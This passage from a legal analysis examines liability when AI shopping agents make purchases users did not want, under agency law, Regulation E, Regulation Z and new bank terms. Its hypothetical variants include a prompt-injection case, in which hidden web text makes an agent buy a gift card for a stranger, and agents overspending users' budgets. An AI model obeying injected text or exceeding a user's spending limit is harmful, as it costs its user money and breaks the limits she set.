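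Contract terms create a similar problem. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, points out that the more an agent can choose for itself, the harder it is to treat the final transaction as one the user agreed to. His example is a household agent that buys a suitable replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The user authorized a replacement, but it is unclear whether she authorized the subscription. A human assistant who read the terms would probably have asked her.

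### Apparent authority

A purchase without actual authority can still bind Dana if the agent had apparent authority. The airline would have to show that it reasonably believed the agent could act for her, and that this belief is traceable to something she did or communicated. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Any private limits Dana set do not matter if the airline had no reason to know of them.

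Suppose an employer sends an employee to a shop with the company's card and privately tells her to spend no more than $500. She spends $740 on goods of the kind the company usually buys. If the shop reasonably believed that she had permission, the employer has to pay the shop and raise the overspending with her. The airline will argue that variant B is the same, because Dana gave her agent a working card and her passenger details and the agent bought an ordinary ticket. Dana can dispute how much a seller may infer from a card. American courts have also had to decide that question in credit card cases.

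This comparison assumes that the airline knows it is dealing with an agent. It may think that Dana is clicking the buttons herself. Perplexity, for example, chose not to signal to Amazon's site when a user had activated the assistant. An airline that doesn't know an agent exists can hardly have a belief about the agent's authority, so the usual test for apparent authority does not quite fit.

The closest rule concerns undisclosed principals, where the third party knows the agent but doesn't know the agent is acting for someone else. Such a principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably expect. Dana's case is the reverse, because the airline knows about her but not the agent. Still, the reason for the rule seems to apply, since a seller shouldn't lose because of an instruction it couldn't see. A court unwilling to extend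 the rule that far could reach the same result by treating the agent as Dana's instrument.

In variant C, an honest gift card seller is in much the same position as the airline in variant B. The seller doesn't know that Dana hired the agent to book flights. But a seller that planted the hidden text or knew about it could not reasonably believe that she had authorized the purchase. In variant D, as with mistake, only an airline that sold the whole journey has reason to doubt that Dana approved the connection.

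The requirement of reasonable belief protects businesses too. Gilbert + Tobin describes a man who talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into selling him a new car for $1. The dealer had put the chatbot on its site to talk to customers, but no reasonable buyer would believe it had authority to sell at that price.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Dana tells her agent to stop buying, its actual authority ends when the message reaches it. But a shop that knows the agent from earlier purchases can still assume it is authorized until the shop has reason to think otherwise. Dana may therefore need to tell the shop as well.

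### Estoppel

If Dana did nothing to suggest that anyone could act for her, a merchant may still try to use estoppel to prevent her from denying that the purchase was on her account. The merchant must show that it justifiably changed its position for the worse because it believed the purchase was on her account. It must also show that she caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it.

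The gift card seller in variant C could argue that Dana was careless to let an agent with access to her card browse the open web, particularly if the provider had warned her about prompt injection. That argument seems weak when providers sell their agents for exactly this use. The seller could more easily show a loss, since the stranger has probably spent the $400. The airline in variant B might have no loss if it can still resell the seat. But if Dana notices the booking, realizes that the airline is relying on it and stays silent until the flight leaves, the airline could more easily prove both carelessness and loss.

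### Ratification

Ratification is the later acceptance of an unauthorized act, and it has the same effect as authority given beforehand. The merchant must show that Dana knew the material facts and accepted the purchase, in words or by conduct that reasonably implied acceptance. Keeping the goods can be enough, and so can silence if someone who objected would have been expected to speak up. She has to accept the whole transaction or none of it, so she can't keep the $740 ticket and pay only $500.

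Dana has ratified the purchase in variant B if she reads the confirmation and takes the flight, but not if she complains the same day. The law sets no fixed deadline for complaining, though a 1972 American case about an insurer's computer gives some idea of how a court might treat delay.

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian at about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969. Later that morning he mailed the premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The company's computer, which had no information about the accident, reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., 44 minutes before the crash. State Farm mailed him the reinstatement notice on 10 October and did not tell him until 18 November that the accident wasn't covered. In court it blamed the "inexorable processes of a computer." Judge Murrah (1972), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile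 Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the company to the policy.

The decision was narrower than that line, which taken alone suggests that a company must answer for whatever its computer does. The court found a waiver, which under Kansas law requires a party to give up a known right intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the company mailed the notice. Waiver and ratification are different doctrines, but both depend heavily on what a person knew when she failed to object, so a user who has just discovered her agent's purchase is in a much better position than State Farm was.

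What Dana knows is less clear if the confirmation is unread in her inbox. Murrah held that State Farm had notice of anything it could conveniently have learned by inquiring. The Restatement's rule on ratification is more favorable to the principal. Her acceptance of a transaction does not bind her if she doesn't know a material fact and doesn't realize that she lacks that knowledge. If Dana sees the email and decides not to open it, she probably takes the risk of not knowing what it says.

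If the AI agent manages Dana's inbox and has processed the email, a court that treats the software as an agent might find that she knew about the purchase, because the law usually attributes a human agent's knowledge to the principal. If the software is only an instrument, it has no knowledge to attribute. The analogy with human agents could therefore hurt Dana here, even though it helps her contest the agent's authority.

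In variant D, Dana might see the flight times and keep the ticket for weeks without knowing that she must clear customs between flights. The airline would struggle to show that she knowingly accepted an impossible connection. In variant C, she ratifies the purchase if she finds the gift card in her account and spends it. If the stranger took the card, she has no benefit to keep, and the seller would have to rely on her silence as evidence of ratification.

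### Strict attribution or a defense of malfunction

Under these tests, honest sellers can often hold Dana to purchases she did not want. Some scholars, including Ayres and Balkin, would reach that result more directly. The law professor Hoffman argues in his newsletter, profhoffman, that UETA and E-SIGN already attribute whatever the agent did to the person who deployed it. Gilbert + Tobin reports a related argument by a writer named Oliver that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is openly offering to accept the terms it negotiates. Oliver's approach would spare courts a difficult and expensive inquiry into what a program believed. But if the airline did not know that Dana was using such a program, it is hard to see what she offered the airline.

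Ayres and Balkin devote only one sentence to the point that a user can't escape a contract by pleading ignorance. Their broader principle is that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. That principle supports treating the two kinds of agent equally. Under the ordinary rules, a person can escape a contract that her human agent made with neither actual nor apparent authority. Equal treatment would give Dana the same defense, while strict attribution would leave her worse off than if she had used a human agent.

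Others would give Dana more protection than she would have with a human agent, through a separate defense of malfunction or manipulation like the one in the 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters. The case for this defense is strongest in variant C, because Dana couldn't see the hidden text, and dishonest sellers would profit from planting more of it if such purchases always bound the user. But a dishonest seller already fails the test for apparent authority, so the new defense would mainly shift losses to honest sellers.

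A defense for ordinary malfunctions is harder to justify. Gilbert + Tobin reports a study in which older AI agents buying a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. If malfunctions are anywhere near that common, such a defense could undo many sales. The provider, unlike the merchant, can test the agent and block payments above a limit. So it seems fairer to hold Dana to her contract with an honest seller and let her recover from the provider, as long as she has a realistic claim.

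### Dana against the agent provider

Whether she has one is uncertain. Goodwin expects courts to decide disputes between users and providers case by case under the common law, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Dana's position would be strong if the provider were legally her agent, which it can be because, unlike its software, it is a company. It would have to follow her lawful instructions, act only within its authority, take reasonable care and be loyal to her. Under the Restatement, it also could not take a commission from an airline for her booking unless she consented after proper disclosure. In variant B, it would have broken her instruction. If she used the ticket, she could claim the extra $240, provided she would otherwise have found a suitable flight for $500.

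The provider will answer that it only supplied a tool and never agreed to act for Dana, and its terms may say so expressly. Courts look at the substance of a relationship as well as its label, but *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives the provider some support. Another difficulty, according to *AI Agents are not ready*, is that the user and the companies that train, host and build on a model all shape an agent's behavior. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent. If Dana uses a shopping app built on another company's model, it may be hard to show which company caused the $740 booking.

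Dana could also sue the provider for breach of contract or negligence. Ayres and Balkin would treat an AI program that causes harm much like a defectively designed product, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. However, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. That would leave Dana with her contract claim, and the provider's terms may limit its liability or require arbitration. Patel thinks users have a better argument than usual against unfair terms that an agent accepted at checkout, because the user never visited the page. The argument is much weaker against the provider if Dana accepted its terms herself when she signed up.

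The terms and settings also affect how a court fills the gaps in Dana's instruction. Goodwin advises providers to specify how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user did not mention. In variant D, a clear statement that the agent may choose any connection would help the provider, though a court might doubt that it covers connections that are impossible to make. Such a statement would not excuse the purchase in variant B, because Dana specified the price.

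Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provider couldn't defend the $740 booking by arguing that its model chose the fare on its own. But Dana would still have to prove every element of her claim, and the provider could dispute causation or foreseeability, blame someone else or rely on a limit in its terms. In variant C, for instance, it could blame the stranger who planted the hidden text. Dana would then have to show that the provider should have guarded against such attacks.

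AB 316 applies to people who use AI as well as the companies that develop it. If the airline sued Dana in California, she might not be able to defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own, although it is unclear whether an unpaid fare counts as "harm" under the statute. She could still argue that the agent had no authority to buy the ticket.

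## US bank transfers and debit cards under Regulation E

If Dana paid from her bank account, she can first ask her bank to refund the payment as unauthorized, and she may not need to sue the agent provider. Her right to a refund comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. They cover electronic payments from consumers' accounts, such as debit card purchases, online bill payments and transfers through payment apps. Credit cards and business payments have their own rules.

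This right is separate from any contract with the airline. Under agency law, a court could hold Dana to the ticket even if the bank has to refund the payment, or release her from it even if the bank owes her nothing.

### The definition of an unauthorized transfer

Under 12 C.F.R. § 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the consumer received no benefit from it. If any condition is not met, the bank does not have to refund the transfer as unauthorized.

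The definition mentions only actual authority, not apparent authority, so a payment can be unauthorized even if it looked normal to the bank or the shop. The definition therefore protects consumers more than agency law, which would let the airline rely on appearances.

The regulation does not define "benefit." In variant C, where hidden text on a web page leads Dana's agent to buy a gift card, she gets no benefit if a stranger has spent it. In variant B, the $740 ticket clearly benefits her if she takes the flight. If she rejects it the same day, the bank can argue that she holds something of value, and she can respond that a ticket she never wanted and has tried to return does not benefit her.

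### The exception for a person the consumer gave access to

An exception to the definition removes much of the protection that the word "actual" gives consumers. A transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer furnished an access device to the person who initiated it, unless she had already notified the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. An access device is a card, code or other means that a consumer can use to make electronic transfers from her account.

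An official comment on the regulation applies this to a helper, such as a relative or co-worker, who exceeds the limits the consumer set. The consumer is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. Suppose Dana gives her brother her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $100, but he withdraws $600 and keeps the extra $500. He had no actual authority to take that $500 and she got nothing from it, but she can't recover it from the bank. The bank doesn't have to show that it believed he had permission.

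The rule is stricter than Goodwin's description of such a transfer as "presumed authorized," because a consumer can usually rebut a presumption with evidence. Dana would still lose if she produced a signed note limiting her brother to $100. She stops being liable only for transfers made after she notifies the bank. Telling an AI agent to stop buying, or deleting her card from its settings, does not notify the bank.

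The exception does not cover a person who obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery, and another official comment treats that person's transfers as unauthorized. If a caller pretending to be from the bank tricks Dana into reading out her login code, she keeps her protection. The same should be true if she gives her card number to a fake shopping agent built to steal card numbers. The comment does not cover a genuine agent that spends too much, because that agent did not get her card by fraud.

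A transfer that benefits the consumer does not count as unauthorized, so a benefit makes her position worse. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, gets this backwards by stating that the exception does not apply if the consumer received a benefit.

### The burden of proof and the limits on liability

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1693g(b), the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized. To make the consumer bear part of the loss from an unauthorized transfer, the bank must prove that the conditions for her liability are met. The burden matters even before a lawsuit. A bank generally has 10 business days to investigate a consumer's complaint, and if it needs longer, it usually has to credit her account in the meantime.

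A bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorized. Panelists discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). But under the exception, Dana's instruction doesn't matter if she furnished the access device to whoever made the payment. The bank needs to prove only that she gave that person access and had not told the bank to stop accepting his payments. This is harder to prove if the bank's records show only a correct password, since Dana, her agent or a thief could have entered it.

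When a transfer is unauthorized, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen access device:

- If she notifies the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, she owes at most $50.
- If she takes longer, but notifies the bank within 60 days after it sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, she owes at most $500.
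- After those 60 days, she also bears the full amount of any further unauthorized transfers until she notifies the bank.

To hold a consumer liable for more than $50, the bank must prove that earlier notice would have prevented the additional losses. In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns on Monday that a thief has stolen her debit card. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She owes $50 of Tuesday's $100. The bank can also charge her for Thursday's $600, because she had until the end of Wednesday to give notice and doing so would have prevented that transfer. The total would be $650, but her liability is limited to $500.

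The $50 and $500 tiers do not apply if the unauthorized transfer involved no access device, for example if a company debits her account directly without permission. She owes nothing for such transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement. The manual for federal bank examiners gives the same result for transfers that involve no "loss or theft" of an access device.

That may help Dana in variant A, where a thief steals the password to her account with the agent provider and has an agent buy a ticket. She still has her debit card, and she would probably owe nothing if she reported the purchase in time. The bank could argue that the password is a means of access to her bank account, because anyone who has it can spend her money. But the bank can charge her for misuse of an access device only if she had accepted the device and the bank had provided a way to identify her as its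 holder. It's hard to see how a password she chose for another company's website could qualify.

Benton also explains that a bank cannot use a consumer's negligence to increase her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. So the bank can't charge Dana more for using a weak password or ignoring a warning about prompt injection. However, a merchant that relies on estoppel may try to use her carelessness against her.

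### Is an AI agent a "person"?

The comment about helpers gives relatives and co-workers as examples. Goodwin extends it to software without much discussion, treating an AI agent like any other helper who has the user's credentials. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, even though its members would gain from Goodwin's view. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but it leaves open whether someone who lets an AI agent use her account has "provided" an access device, and what happens when an agent exceeds its authorization or an attacker compromises it.

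Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation. An AI agent is neither, so Dana can argue that she never furnished her card to a "person" and that the exception does not apply. But a transfer is unauthorized only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the software is not a person and nobody else was involved, Dana made the payment herself with a tool, and it does not count as unauthorized even without the exception.

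The agent provider, however, is a company and therefore a person. Dana stored her card with the provider, whose servers run the agent, so the bank can argue that she furnished an access device to the provider and that the provider initiated the payment. The provider would probably dislike this argument because it prefers to be treated as the supplier of a tool. *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives the provider some support, but the court was interpreting an anti-hacking law with different wording.

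Payment tokens like those in ChatGPT Wallet slightly complicate the bank's argument, because the provider could say it never had Dana's card. But a court would more likely ask whether she gave the company the means to spend her money, and she did. Her argument would be stronger if the token worked only for a single approved purchase and somebody used it for another, because she would have given access only for the purchase she approved. Even then, the bank could compare the provider to Dana's brother, who also had permission for only one withdrawal.

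#### Variant B, the ticket over the limit

Dana loses whether she or the provider initiated the $740 payment. If the agent is her tool, she initiated it. If the provider initiated it, she had furnished the provider with her card, so the provider is like a helper who exceeded the limit she set. To win, she would have to show that the provider initiated the payment and that she had not given it access to her card, which is implausible because she stored her card there so that its agent could pay.

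She could instead claim that the payment was an incorrect transfer, which Dickinson Bradshaw points out is another kind of "error" for which a bank can be liable. But the airline charged $740 and the bank paid $740, so the mistake was in the choice of ticket, not the transfer. The same is true of variant D, where the agent buys a $480 ticket with an impossible connection.

#### Variant C, the gift card

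The outcome depends on who counts as the initiator. If the agent is Dana's tool, she can argue that the stranger who wrote the hidden text initiated the payment through it. The closest comparison is malicious software that takes over her computer and sends money from her bank account. Few people would say she made that payment just because it was her computer. If the stranger is the initiator, the payment would be unauthorized, because he had no authority, she got no benefit, and she never gave him access to anything.

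If the provider initiated the payment, it is like a human assistant who has Dana's card and is tricked by a con artist into making a payment. Dana furnished the card to the assistant, so the exception applies and she bears the loss. The comment about fraud does not clearly protect her, because it covers a person who obtained the access device from the consumer, and the stranger deceived the agent without ever obtaining her card.

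The comparison with malicious software seems better than the one with a human assistant. An assistant who is deceived has still made a decision about his employer's money, whereas the agent treated a stranger's words as part of its instructions. It would also be odd to protect a consumer when a criminal tricks her but not when a criminal tricks her software. Still, the bank has a serious argument, particularly if the provider's servers chose and carried out every step.

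#### Variant A, the stolen login

Dana should be protected in variant A. The thief is a person other than the consumer, he had no authority, she got no benefit, and she did not give him the password. The bank could argue that the provider made the payment with a card she had given it, regardless of whose orders it was following. But that argument would also leave consumers unprotected when a thief breaks into a payment app with a stored card, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. Her difficulty is more likely to be practical. The bank has the burden of proof, but all its records point to her, and she may need the provider's login history to rebut them.

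Goodwin is probably right that the law largely settles disputes between a user and her bank when an agent merely overspends, but the Association's doubts are justified when an outsider has misled or taken over the agent. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers for financial firms expect AI agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

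### Banks shut agents out and change their terms

The largest US banks have acted before courts could answer these questions. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were locking agents out. It added that some of these banks were helping to design an official way in for Meta, so they may object more to agents that use a customer's password than to AI agents in general.

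Blocking such logins does not stop every payment by an agent. Dana's bank may recognize and stop her agent if it logs in to the bank's website to send money, but if the agent enters her stored debit card at an airline's checkout, the bank sees only a card payment.

In November several banks changed their terms as well. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reported that they were telling customers they would bear the consequences themselves if an agent made a mistake or was hacked. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, said that Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act and hold the customer responsible even for losses from hacking. The report also named PNC and Citizens among the banks that had changed their terms. Colliander (2026), in the Swedish article *Bankerna*,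 noted that the banks were tightening these terms while building their own AI assistants.

Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests submitted through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." The bank also reserved the right to block such tools. The terms took effect on 24 November and bound anyone who kept using the bank's online services after that date, even if they had not clicked anything to accept.

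The agreement is blunter than the notice. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15, under which an AI agent's instructions and transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification." Another sentence reads, "Your use of any AI Agent is AT YOUR OWN RISK."

The wording closely follows the definition in Regulation E. If Dana "initiated" the payment, no other person did, and if she "authorized" it, whoever made it had authority to do so. So a bank that could rely on Section 15 would not need to decide whether an AI agent or its provider is a person.

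### The ban on waiver

However, a bank can't change the definition by contract. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1693l, no agreement between a consumer and anyone else may waive her rights under the Act, though it may give her more protection. An official comment on Regulation E also bars a bank from using an agreement to impose greater liability for unauthorized transfers than the regulation allows.

Section 15 changes little in variant B, since Dana bears the loss on the overpriced ticket even without it. In variant A, it would make her responsible for a thief's purchase that the law treats as unauthorized, so she should be able to disregard it. She should also be able to disregard Citi's reported term on hacking where it covers transfers the Act treats as unauthorized. In variant C, the court first has to decide who initiated the gift card payment. If the stranger did, the term can't make the payment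 count as Dana's.

An agent's authority has to come from what Dana told the agent or its provider, not from her bank's standard form. A bank might argue that Section 15 waives nothing because a customer who accepts it has authorized whatever her agent does. The Act does let consumers give other people broad authority, but if a standard form were enough, a bank could also write that anyone who enters the customer's PIN acts with her authority, and she would lose her protection against thieves. In variant B, Dana told the agent to spend less than $500, and accepting her bank's form by continuing to log in doesn't change that limit.

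The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation E, took a similar view in FAQs it published in 2021. It said a bank could not rely on a contract term that removed Regulation E's protection from customers who had shared account information with a third party, but it accepted that a customer might in some cases have given the third party actual authority. The FAQs do not bind courts or mention AI agents, but they address nearly the same question.

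An older rule in Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which covers human delegates whom the customer lets into her account, takes more care to stay within the law. In the May 2026 version, their transactions count as authorized by her, "including those you did not want or intend," and she is solely responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law." That exception probably keeps the rule valid, but it also means that the rule adds little where Regulation E protects her. A customer who reads that she is solely responsible may not realize this, and may never ask for a refund she is entitled to.

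The agreement may not apply to Dana's purchase. It governs the bank's online and mobile services and leaves a customer's separate account agreements in effect. An agent that logs in to Wells Fargo's website to send a transfer is using those services, but an agent that pays an airline with a stored debit card number may not be. In that case, the terms for the card and the deposit account matter more.

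A court may not rule on any of this for some time. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars class actions, and few people would pursue a $740 dispute alone. American courts usually enforce both kinds of clause, even for claims under the Act.

### Federal inaction and California's inquiry

That leaves much of the work to regulators. When the Consumer Bankers Association published its paper in January 2026, federal regulators had issued no guidance specific to payments by AI agents and had not indicated that they would. The CFPB was reconsidering its rules on consumers' right to share their financial data, which could help agents get official access to accounts, but the law behind those rules doesn't address who bears the loss from a bad payment. The CFPB's operations have also been substantially curtailed since February 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Rohit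 Chopra Outlines Enforcement Priorities*, and state regulators are increasingly acting on their own.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

California has gone furthest. Rohit Chopra, who directed the CFPB when it published the last of its 2021 answers, leads the state's new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which began work in July 2026. At the end of August he announced that the agency would investigate whether businesses were using AI to undermine longstanding consumer protections, according to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026). On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*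 (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave AI agents access to their accounts.

The word "unfairly" could matter. Dana has to show that the payment was unauthorized to defeat Section 15 under the federal Act, whereas a regulator that relies on a law against unfair or deceptive practices may be able to challenge the term before anyone loses money, by arguing that it misleads customers about rights they still have. California would have a weaker case against variant B, because there the bank's terms describe federal law more or less correctly. Federal law also limits a state's power to supervise national banks such as Wells Fargo and Citi, so the state might have to sue them instead of ordering them to change their terms.

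## US credit cards and the card networks' rules

If Dana paid for the flight with a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act, implemented by Regulation Z, limits what she owes for unauthorized charges. Regulation E does not apply. Most of the Act protects only consumers, but its limit on liability also covers business cards, so several of the leading cases involve companies.

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1602(p), a use of a credit card is unauthorized if it is made by someone other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit. The debit card rule mentions only actual authority. Including apparent authority gives credit card issuers an extra argument, because a charge the cardholder never permitted can still count as authorized if she made it look permitted. An official comment on Regulation Z leaves it to state law whether such authority exists,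 so judges turn to agency law and consider whether a third party reasonably believed in the authority because of something the principal did.

### The $50 cap and the burden of proof

A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and nothing for charges made after she notifies the issuer. The issuer can collect the $50 only if it meets the conditions in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1643*. For example, it must have warned her of the potential liability, told her how to report a lost card, and provided a way to identify the user as the person entitled to use the card. According to another official comment, an issuer fails this last condition when someone orders by telephone or online with only the information printed on the card. AI agents buy online, so Dana would often owe nothing for an unauthorized purchase.

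America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* points out that Regulation Z, unlike Regulation E, sets no deadline for reporting unauthorized use.

Under section 1643, as published on GovInfo, an issuer that sues to collect must prove either that the use was authorized or that it met the conditions for charging the cardholder up to $50. In *Crestar Bank v. Cheevers*, an opinion on the DC Courts website, the bank sued Eric Cheevers for $4,231.76 plus interest, and he denied making or authorizing most of the charges. The bank lost because it could prove neither point. The court also held that Cheevers could rely on section 1643 without having sent the bank a formal billing complaint.

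The cap does not apply if the use was authorized. *Credit Cards, Credit Reports and Fraud* explains that once a court finds actual, implied or apparent authority, the card agreement and state law determine what the cardholder owes. Dana would then normally owe the whole $740.

### Lending a card

In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. Martin said he had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account go over $1,000. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals held that the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use did not protect him, because someone who voluntarily lets another person use his card has authorized the use, even if that person ignores his limit. The judges worried that dishonest cardholders could otherwise let their friends run up charges and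 then pay only $50.

*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) explains more carefully why the limit didn't matter. Towers had a card for buying aircraft fuel and let the pilot of its leased jet use it for flights by Towers executives. The pilot also used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, which Towers had not agreed to pay for. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the pilot had apparent authority because Towers had voluntarily given him the card and the fuel sellers could not tell a charter flight from any other. The court added that a person who gets a card by theft or fraud does not have apparent authority just because he holds it.

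Towers also argued that it had warned the issuer, but the court did not think this made later charges unauthorized, since the sellers would not know about the warning. A later official comment on Regulation Z, however, ends a cardholder's liability for a borrower's overspending once she notifies the issuer that the borrower may no longer use the card, much like the debit rule on helpers. The two definitions differ, but under either one, a person who lends a card usually bears the loss if the borrower overspends.

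### Statements nobody read

The word "apparent" matters more when the cardholder never lent the card. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), a real estate executive's assistant secretly obtained cards in her own name on his and his firm's accounts. She charged more than $300,000 over about a year and a half and paid most of the bills with forged checks. American Express sent monthly statements listing her charges, but the executive did not examine them.

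The Second Circuit held that the assistant had no apparent authority at first, because she had obtained the cards by fraud. But a cardholder's careless failure to examine statements can create apparent authority for later charges. American Express therefore had to bear the losses incurred before the executive had a reasonable opportunity to review the first statements, and he had to bear the rest.

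In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), an accounting manager had American Express add her to her company's account without the company's knowledge, then charged more than $130,000. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the company gave her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills without protest, which led American Express to believe that she had permission. The court disagreed with part of *Minskoff*, holding that failing to read the statements did not by itself create apparent authority. It sent the case back to the trial court to determine when American Express's belief had become reasonable.

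The reasoning in *DBI* fits agency law better, because an issuer can see whether a customer pays but not whether she reads her mail. The difference between the two decisions matters for a customer who leaves a statement unopened and unpaid, but they lead to much the same result for one who pays automatically each month.

Regulation E, by contrast, penalizes debit card holders for late reporting but not for carelessness as such.

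### From borrowed cards to AI agents

Dana will probably have to pay in variant B, where the agent paid $740 despite a $500 limit. The issuer would compare her with Martin and Towers. She stored her card with the agent provider so its agent could spend money, and the airline had no more reason to question the fare than the fuel sellers had to ask who was on the plane. Goodwin thinks the test arguably covers an agent that exceeds its authority. America's Credit Unions likewise tells its members that authority can continue when someone uses a card for a purpose the cardholder did not agree to.

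She can reply that the fuel sellers knew they were dealing with a pilot, whereas the airline may not have known that an agent was involved. This argument won't help if a court treats the software as her tool, because she would then have used the card herself.

The payment systems that the card networks are building for agents may help Dana more. On its developer site, Visa describes checking each request for payment credentials against the user's authenticated instructions, then checking the merchant's request for payment against the credential request. Visa's *Security and Trust* says that agent purchases will carry their own identifiers, so banks can treat them differently. Suppose Dana's instructions included her $500 limit and the $740 charge went through anyway. The airline still could not see the limit, but an issuer that received it, or relied on a network that had it, would struggle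 to argue that it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend $740.

*Martin* weighs against Dana on this point, because the cardholder lost even though he said he had told American Express about his $1,000 ceiling. However, his letter was about the total on his account, whereas Visa presents its checks as a way to make each purchase match the user's instructions. Whose belief counts is also unsettled. The court in *Towers* looked at what the sellers believed, while the court in *DBI* looked at what the issuer believed, an approach that would help Dana more.

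In variant C, where hidden text on a web page made the agent buy a $400 gift card, Dana has a stronger argument than with a debit card. The Regulation E comment on fraud covers a person who obtained the access device from the consumer. The Regulation Z comment also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud or robbery. The stranger never had Dana's card, but he arguably initiated the purchase by fraud. The issuer can still argue that the provider made the payment and had her permission to use the card. The Regulation Z comment's broader wording weakens that argument, though its drafters were not thinking of software that strangers can mislead.

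In variant A, a thief with Dana's password has no authority at first, for the same reason as the assistant in *Minskoff*. If he keeps buying and she keeps paying her bills, she may become responsible for the later purchases. This is more likely if an AI agent handles her bills as well as her shopping. The employees in *Minskoff* and *DBI* escaped notice partly because they handled the payments themselves. Similarly, an agent that pays the card bill without telling Dana what is on it would leave her unaware of the thief's purchases, while the issuer would see a customer who pays on time. A court might expect less of a consumer than of a company with an accounting department, but neither decision clearly limits its reasoning to companies.

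### When the purchase is not what was agreed

A cardholder can also dispute a purchase that she admits she authorized. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, part of the Truth in Lending Act, billing errors include charges for goods or services that the cardholder or her "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Examples in the official comments include late delivery and delivery of something other than what the parties agreed on.

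To make a billing complaint, Dana must send written notice within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the complaint. She does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. Section 1643 does not impose the 60-day deadline on a claim of unauthorized use.

This route may work better for her in variant D, where the agent booked a $480 flight with an impossible connection. A claim that she never authorized the purchase is weak, because she gave the provider her card and the agent kept to her limit. But if one airline sold both flights as a single journey, she can argue that it agreed to take her to her destination and that the itinerary it sold can't get her there. She doesn't have to prove what she told the agent, and the issuer can't rebut this argument by saying that the agent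 had authority.

The airline will say that it promised two flights at stated times and will operate both. The issuer might add that the agent, as Dana's designee, accepted the ticket for her. But the agent agreed to buy a flight, which is different from accepting the flight itself, so she should complain before she travels. If two airlines sold the flights separately, each will deliver what it agreed to, and she has little basis for a complaint.

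The same is true of variant B. "As agreed" refers to the deal with the seller, not to Dana's instructions to her agent, and the airline is ready to provide the $740 flight it sold.

Section 1666i of the Act also lets a cardholder raise against the issuer most claims and defenses, other than tort claims, that she has against the merchant. In variant D, Dana could use it to argue that the airline should have noticed her mistake. She must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the airline, and she can withhold only what she still owes on the purchase. The price must generally be over $50, and the sale must have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online sale takes place, so it can be hard to predict whether the sale meets the last condition.

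Goodwin warns merchants that consumers who simply dislike what an agent chose have a reason to describe the purchase as a failure of acceptance or delivery. If a reasonable investigation supports the consumer's claim, the issuer must credit the account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

### How a chargeback works

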